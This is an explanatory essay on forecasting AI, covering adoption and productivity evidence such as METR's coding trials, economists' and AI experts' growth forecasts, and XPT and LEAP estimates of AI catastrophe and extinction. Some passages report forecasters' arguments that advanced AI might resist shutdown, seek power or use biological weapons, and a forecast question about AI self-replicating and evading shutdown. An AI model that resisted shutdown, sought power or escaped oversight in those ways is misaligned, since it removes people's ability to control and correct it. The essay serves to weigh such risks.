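| Regulation | Officials who approve such products, and lawyers who deal with them |
| Liability | Insurers and the customers' own lawyers |
| Reliability | People who have used the system in their daily work |
| Cost | Buyers in the industry, and AI companies for future prices |
| Time to reorganise | Managers who have introduced earlier tools, and economic historians |

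High benchmark scores don't guarantee reliability at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index.

These obstacles suggest a simple rule of assuming slow adoption, whatever AI experts expect. Some evidence supports the rule, but its most famous examples support it less than they seem to.

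### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, Hinton has withdrawn the prediction, and the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

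The Mayo Clinic adopted AI and hired more radiologists at the same time, though one hospital can't represent a whole profession. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and faster reading may lead doctors to order more scans. A hospital manager might have foreseen this more easily than an AI researcher.

The driverless-car forecasts failed for a different reason. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience the technology. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In April 2019 Elon Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year." Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the car to monitor it. In 2026 people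 in several US cities can hail a driverless taxi, but the early estimate on LEAP was that these taxis made only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips.

Musk had allowed for slow regulators, saying that Tesla wouldn't have approval everywhere. He was mainly wrong about what the cars would be able to do, so his forecast isn't good evidence that adoption lags behind capability. Both men also led companies that stood to gain from optimism. People remember these forecasts because they failed, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

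### A trial of AI coding tools

A randomised trial by METR is better evidence, because several groups forecast the result in advance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

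The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR also gave experts in economics and machine learning a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the result.

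| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A forecast of no effect would have missed by 19 percentage points. The programmers, who knew the projects best, missed by 43, and the experts in AI and in economics both missed by almost 60. After finishing the tasks, the programmers still wrongly thought AI had saved them time. People's reports of their own productivity are therefore weak evidence, even when they have just done the work.

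A base rate from earlier research would also have failed. Two experiments had found that AI made coding tasks 21% and 56% faster, but the tasks were artificial. One was to write a very basic web server, which has little in common with working on a million-line codebase that the programmer already knows well. The experts may have taken an outside view based on these experiments, which were a poor reference class.

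The trial was small, and plausible slowdowns ranged from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result didn't mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models wouldn't help the same people.

### METR's later results

Later models probably did help programmers work faster. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9%.

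The true gain may be larger, because some programmers were no longer willing to work without AI and stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably further discouraged people from taking part. METR considers the results unreliable for these reasons.

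An outside reanalysis supports the idea that the missing tasks matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, and they tended to hold those tasks back.

If the later figure of 18% for the returning group is roughly right, the programmers' original forecast of 24% was only about 6 points off less than a year later. A forecast of no effect, which was more accurate than everyone's in the first trial, would have been about 18 points off. A base rate for the effect of AI tools can become outdated quickly because the tools keep changing.

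Surveys suggest much larger gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean taking 67% less time. METR also asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, since people may use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

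Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

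METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 isn't enough to forecast AI's total effect on productivity, because everyone in it used AI and such a forecast needs a comparison with work done without AI.

Faster coding may not lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents, which can complete long tasks with little help, raised the number of lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. But Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed work and could rule out one larger than 12%.

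The bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. Suppose that writing code takes a third of the time needed to release a feature. Halving that time would shorten the whole job by only a sixth, and by less if reviewers then had more code to check. Employment didn't change noticeably either. Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total employment, but for engineers alone they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

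### Revenue rose faster than forecast

AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than slow adoption would have suggested. Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The respondents underestimated revenue even though they were unusually bullish about AI and had been fairly accurate on most benchmarks.

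Part of the problem was the baseline. The survey gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, but this used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $6.4 billion. We can estimate how much the old figure mattered by keeping the growth that the median forecast implied, 16 / 4.7 or about 3.4 times, and applying it to the newer figure:

| Method | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
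|---|---|
| No change from the newer figure | $6.4 billion |
| Median forecast | $16 billion |
| Same growth from the newer figure | $21.8 billion |
| Actual | $30.4 billion |

The old baseline therefore explains about 40% of the miss. Most of the rest came from revenue growth, which turned out to be about 4.8-fold. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total.

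The same respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been around 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast.

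Some people who gave high forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract attention. But people who worry about AI may still name something else as the most important problem, so they would have to rank AI above every other concern to name it. Revenue, by contrast, can rise with each new paying customer.

### What economists, AI experts and superforecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the largest comparison of economic forecasts. It reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked in the industry and half in policy. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

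Participants gave an overall forecast for each quantity, plus forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, though firms may not be using it yet. The table gives median forecasts for about 2050. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in early 2026.

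| Forecast for about 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Yearly economic growth, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labour-force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% |
| Labour-force participation, rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% |
| Work hours assisted by AI, rapid AI progress | 62% | 60% | 33% |

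The AI experts' and economists' overall forecasts are close, but if AI progress is rapid, the AI experts expect growth of 5.3% a year and the economists expect 3.5%. An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.3% and 20 years at 3.5%. In the same scenario, the AI experts expect 8% unemployment and the economists 6%. The superforecasters expect far less use of AI at work than either group, but slightly more growth than the economists.

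The economists' slow and rapid scenarios differ by 4.2 percentage points in labour force participation by 2050, or roughly 10 million people. An ageing population explains much of the rest of the decline in participation. On LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question about the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have at most a year of experience. The share was 7%, and the median expert expected 7.8% in 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10%. The experts' forecast is close to no change, but the share was 15% as recently as 2023, so either figure is a plausible baseline.

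#### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite from economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variation in those forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

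Their other figures show why the gap is so large. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. In the median forecasts, rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

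This result depends on how little growth most economists expect from very capable AI. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 20% growth, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by more than two percentage points. The paper therefore shows only that capabilities matter little to the forecast of someone who shares the typical economist's view of how they affect growth.

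The scenarios also combined many abilities, so two people could both assume "rapid" progress and imagine different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants' explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in similar ways. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to historical figures. When LEAP panellists answered similar questions in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

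Nobody can yet say whether economists or AI experts are right. Economists know more about how earlier technologies affected growth, which is a reason to prefer their forecasts if AI has similar effects. AI experts may better understand what it would mean for AI to outperform people at most tasks, which no economist has data on.

### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

The best-known argument for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, they divide the process into four steps, each of which takes time. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

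Their historical comparison is the electrification of factories. At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades. The code-review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found looks like a small modern example, since the firms had bought the new tool but had not yet changed the rest of the process.

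Slow adoption can also delay the technology itself. Narayanan, in slides for a World Bank conference, argues that AI has used up most of what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because companies could improve them only by putting them on the road. Narayanan also reports that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming an hour of work with AI is 25% more productive.

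The strongest reply is that AI needs no new wiring, because people can use it on computers they already own, often without their employer reorganising anything. Recent adoption has also been very fast. The three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. METR reported that by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent first released a year earlier, was writing about 4% of the code changes on the software site GitHub. The programmers who refused to work without AI had also changed their habits within months.

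But $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of the US economy, and some of it came from customers abroad. A product can spread quickly and still have little effect on total output. Individuals and software teams, who face fewer legal obstacles than hospitals or banks, also accounted for most of the fast adoption. These figures are good evidence against slow adoption but much weaker evidence against slow economic effects.

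AI might also become capable enough to speed up the later steps, for example by redesigning a firm's software and procedures itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such AI will arrive soon. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide work excludes "superintelligent" AI, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as usually described. In the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence mostly inside its own laboratory, where slow adoption by customers can't hold it back. Part of this dispute about adoption is therefore about how capable AI will become.

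Base rates of slow adoption have been more accurate than informed forecasts about radiologists' jobs, the first coding trial and public concern, and they would have improved the XPT forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture. They were much worse for AI revenue. They seem to work best when many people or organisations must change before the outcome can happen, and worst when each customer can decide alone.

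### Splitting the question in two

A forecaster can handle this by forecasting the capability and the adoption separately. Let *c* be the chance that AI can do the task early enough to matter, *a* the chance that the effect follows if it can, and *b* the chance of the same effect if it can't:

Chance of the effect = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether AI will handle half of all calls to US insurance companies by the end of 2029. The forecaster sees an 80% chance that AI can do this reliably by the end of 2027, which leaves two years for adoption. The chance that insurers hand over half of their calls in time is 15% if AI can do this by then and 2% if it can't. The forecast is then 0.80 × 15% + 0.20 × 2%, or about 12%. Being certain about the capability would raise the forecast only to 15%, but doubling the 15% adoption estimate to 30% would raise it to about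 24%. The forecaster should therefore spend more time talking to insurers than to AI researchers.

For a quantity such as economic growth, the forecaster can average over scenarios. The economists gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, with median growth forecasts for 2030 of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

This matches the economists' overall forecast. A reader who expects faster AI progress can change the probabilities and keep the economists' estimates of each scenario's effects. With probabilities of 10% for slow progress, 30% for moderate and 60% for rapid, forecast growth is 3.0%.

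The method works best with a few precautions:

1. Word the capability part so that a test could settle it, and use AI experts and capability trends to forecast it.
2. Ask people who know the industry to *assume* that the capability exists and then forecast the effect. An overall forecast already includes their doubts about AI, so multiplying it by *c* would count those doubts twice.
3. Start the adoption part from how long similar tools took to spread in the same industry. If people can start using the product without anyone's permission, extend the recent trend in use or spending instead, and check the date of the latest figure.
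4. For productivity, give measured output more weight than users' own estimates, and check that the measurements cover current models.

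## Weighing forecasts of AI catastrophe that cannot yet be scored

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts estimated how likely AI was to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it. The experts gave probabilities several times higher than the superforecasters did. Nobody can score either group's long-run forecasts for decades. Until then, a reader can examine each group's reasoning and possible biases, and look at related questions that resolve sooner.

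The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe. By his figures, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades.

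Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

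The two groups' forecasts are proportionally closer for later dates. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but for extinction by 2100, it is only 8 times as high.

The superforecasters and experts also roughly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. For 2100, dividing each group's median probability of extinction from AI by its median probability of an AI catastrophe gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. (For nuclear catastrophes, the superforecasters' medians imply about 2%.) So the two groups mainly disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in the first place.

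Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive explanations, hardly moved either side.

### Human survival as a base rate

According to the XPT teams' summaries, forecasters who gave low forecasts argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, that people would defend themselves, and that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled that many others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

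Human survival so far is the obvious base rate for extinction. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first event from the time without one, gives this chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100:

78 / (300,000 + 78 + 1) ≈ 0.03%

For nearly all of those years, however, AI didn't exist. Counting only from 1956, when AI research began, gives a very different answer:

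78 / (66 + 78 + 1) ≈ 54%

The second figure isn't credible either, because the AI of 1970 couldn't have killed anyone on purpose, so surviving it isn't evidence that more capable AI is safe. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,000, and both groups' medians fall between them. People have never lived alongside AI that is more capable than they are at everything, so there are no directly relevant years from which to calculate a base rate.

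Survival is also weak evidence because only survivors can look back on it. If a thousand civilisations each faced a 50% risk of extinction, the 500 or so that survived would all have perfect records. Data on other species avoid this problem because we can observe their extinctions. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century. The superforecasters gave a similar forecast, 0.004% by 2100, for human extinction from causes other than humans. The mammal rate is a sensible starting point for asteroids and volcanoes, but not for dangers that people create.

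The record of failed alarms is somewhat more useful. If *n* comparable alarms have all been false, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of being true. About 30 false alarms would justify the experts' 3%, and about 260 would justify the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it would be hard to find 260 past alarms that resemble this one. Any list of extinction alarms also contains only false ones, because nobody would be left to record a true one. The false alarms are still a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, but they are a much weaker objection to a forecast of 3%, which already implies that the alarm is probably false.

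### The argument from greater capability

The more worried forecasters started from what would be new about advanced AI. An AI more capable than people might resist being shut down or use up resources that people need. It could use biological weapons or attack supply chains, and it might need to succeed only once. These forecasters also compared AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

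The comparison with humans is a single case, and it only partly supports either side. Many mammals survived, and the extinctions took thousands of years. People also design and test AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans were like. On the other hand, people mostly didn't intend the extinctions.

Without a usable base rate, the worried side has to rely on a chain of causes, and small changes to each link make a large difference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar cites, multiplies four probabilities for the period to 2070:

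1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them do seek power, with very harmful results, such as more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).

The product of the four probabilities is about 14%. A forecaster could easily be 20 percentage points too high on all four, and lowering each by that amount reduces the product to 2.4%. Sceptics add that long chains of theoretical reasoning are often wrong. One of the worried participants in a later study replied that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right, so a forecaster could multiply just as many probabilities and conclude that survival is unlikely.

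Neither side's argument rules out the other's estimate. The superforecasters' case is strongest for 2030, because everything would have had to go wrong in a short time. It is weaker for 2100, because it relies on a historical record that predates the technology.

### Twenty-two people look for the source of the disagreement

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two groups just hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by bringing together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had written good explanations. The 11 "concerned" participants, whom the researchers expected to give more than 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy,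 which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the public and political reaction to GPT-4 rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

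The gap is much larger than in the XPT because the researchers chose people who disagreed, so it doesn't represent the difference between experts and superforecasters in general. The study is better evidence about why people disagree, and misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

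#### The questions they expected to change their minds

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions whose answers might change people's forecasts, and participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, they gave the chance of a "yes" by 2030 and their estimate of existential risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated the estimate that a "no" would imply. These are the medians for five of the questions:

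| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk, if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
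| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change at all if the safety researchers became less worried. One sceptic said that these researchers hadn't convinced him before, so he wasn't sure why he should follow them now.

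The METR question was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides more than any other, but only by about 5%. In one typical pair, "Blake", a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and "Yael", who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighting the two outcomes by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities for them gives an expected gap of just under 22 points, about one point less than before.

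This doesn't mean that the participants were stubborn. People with consistent beliefs can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would already have changed them. The answer to a near-term question can be expected to close much of the gap between two people only if they disagree strongly about that answer and would both change their minds a lot once they knew it. The study found no such question. It also didn't measure how participants' views would change if several surprising things happened together, which could matter more than any one of them.

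#### What has happened since

Most of these questions stay open until 2030. The one about novel mathematics has almost certainly resolved "yes", given OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but by their own estimates it should hardly change their views on existential risk. A question about AI's forecasting skill may also resolve "yes", now that an AI system has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

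The METR question appears to be open. METR's main 2026 reports measured the length of tasks AI can finish and how much it speeds up research, not whether it could survive in the wild against people trying to shut it down. Two events that would have reassured the concerned group haven't happened: an enforced international pause of at least six months and a fall in corporate AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level.

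#### A disagreement about timing

The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. For a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100 and the sceptics gave 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%.

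The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to use some powerful systems. These are claims about how fast AI will develop and spread, so they are easier to check than claims about extinction.

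Forecasters can also give extinction a low probability and still be pessimistic about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction and found the focus on extinction misleading.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

Waiting until 2100 won't settle which group forecast better, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity dies out, and survival would be only weak evidence. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

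The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would help in weighing forecasts of long-run risk. Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

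This weakens a common argument for each side. Superforecasters' good records on short-term questions don't show that their low estimates of AI risk are right. And although the experts were more accurate about AI test scores, the 3 to 1 odds in their favour don't apply to forecasts of extinction.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-run risk, though. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak link. The participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes any effect of skill hard to detect. Finally, only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so someone could do well overall by being right about other topics, such as hydrogen.

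Near-term AI questions might not have shown which camp was right. A comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament's finding that the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people expect much the same from the next few years, events in those years can't tell us which of them is right about 2100.

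#### Scoring people on what others think

For dates after 2030, the XPT rewarded participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The participants who predicted this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole.

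That is at most weak support for the sceptics, because the second figure comes from only five people and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical superforecaster's opinions will find those opinions easier to guess, whether or not they are correct.

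Karger and colleagues are more critical of the worried side. They found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. That is plausible, but sceptics' forecasts for 2100 are just as hard to prove wrong, so the same could apply to them. Someone who honestly thinks the danger is decades away would also make extreme forecasts only for distant dates.

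### Objections to each group

Many people study AI risk because they are already worried about it, so a survey of them partly reflects who chose the field. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

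People who choose a field out of worry can still be right about it. Those who look into a danger and find it serious are more likely to keep studying it, so some of the selection may reflect evidence. Specialists in nuclear proliferation also had reasons to exaggerate, but they raised fewer false alarms than generalists did. However, XPT participants who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and disease as well, so at least part of the difference seems to come from a general view of how fragile the world is rather than from knowledge about AI.

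McCluskey raised a different problem in that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only some of the participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues say the XPT's experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

Critics usually object that the superforecasters knew little about AI and made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The study of 22 people partly answers this objection. Its sceptics did assigned reading, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind. They still hardly changed their forecasts, but the group was small and the researchers had picked its members for being sceptical.

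Superforecasters also have no track record on rare events decades away, since most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. No other group has one either. Checking whether someone's 0.38% forecasts are calibrated would take hundreds of questions about catastrophes this unlikely.

Even the form of the question can make a large difference. When the researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, because experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is probably right, but even a much smaller effect could explain the whole eightfold gap between the two groups if it were stronger in one of them.

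### LEAP's forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a LEAP survey on catastrophic risk, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

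Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, but this doesn't show that they have changed their minds about extinction. A catastrophe, as the XPT defined it, would kill about 16 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold. Someone can expect a serious accident and still think that society would react in time to prevent anything much worse.

The smaller event is useful because it could happen soon. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happens by 2050, it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of it happening by 2031 of roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Whether it happens by then will be some evidence about how dangerous AI is in practice, but it won't help to choose between the two groups, because their forecasts are nearly the same.

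LEAP also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which is close to the XPT's wording. Forecasters answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030:

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
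| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The text of the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so we can't tell from it whether their gap with superforecasters has narrowed. The experts' forecast for 2100 seems to have come down. If the LEAP experts' forecast under moderate progress falls between their forecasts for the other two scenarios, their overall forecast is between 2% and 10%, compared with 12% in the XPT. But the two panels are made up of different people. Murphy and colleagues explain that LEAP's 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy, so the lower figure may reflect a broader panel rather than less concern about AI.

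Indirect evidence also suggests that superforecasters' estimates should have risen. After the XPT, 78 of its superforecasters answered further questions. Their median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, but it was 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. These medians imply that they gave AGI less than about a 23% chance of arriving by 2070. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters were giving it at least a 40% chance of arriving by 2047. If they accepted the earlier group's 1% estimate for extinction given AGI, their overall extinction forecast would now be at least 0.4% and perhaps close to 1%.

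This is only a rough adjustment, partly because the definitions of AGI differ. Faster AI progress wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the XPT's experts gave 6% on the same assumption about AGI. The gap has probably narrowed somewhat, but the evidence for this comes from comparing different panels.

### When the exact number matters

A forecaster who needs a figure for the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 should report both groups' estimates, with their dates and definitions. The rough adjustment for faster progress raises the superforecasters' figure to between 0.4% and 1%. The experts' 3% may be somewhat high because of who took part, but nobody knows by how much. Neither group has a good enough record to justify discarding either estimate or giving a figure to two decimal places.

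It is often more useful to check whether a decision depends on which group is right. Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would prevent roughly 3 million deaths on average if the superforecasters' original 0.38% is right, and 25 million if the experts' 3% is right. If the policy is worth its cost at the lower figure, it is also worth its cost at the higher one, so policymakers don't need to settle the disagreement first.

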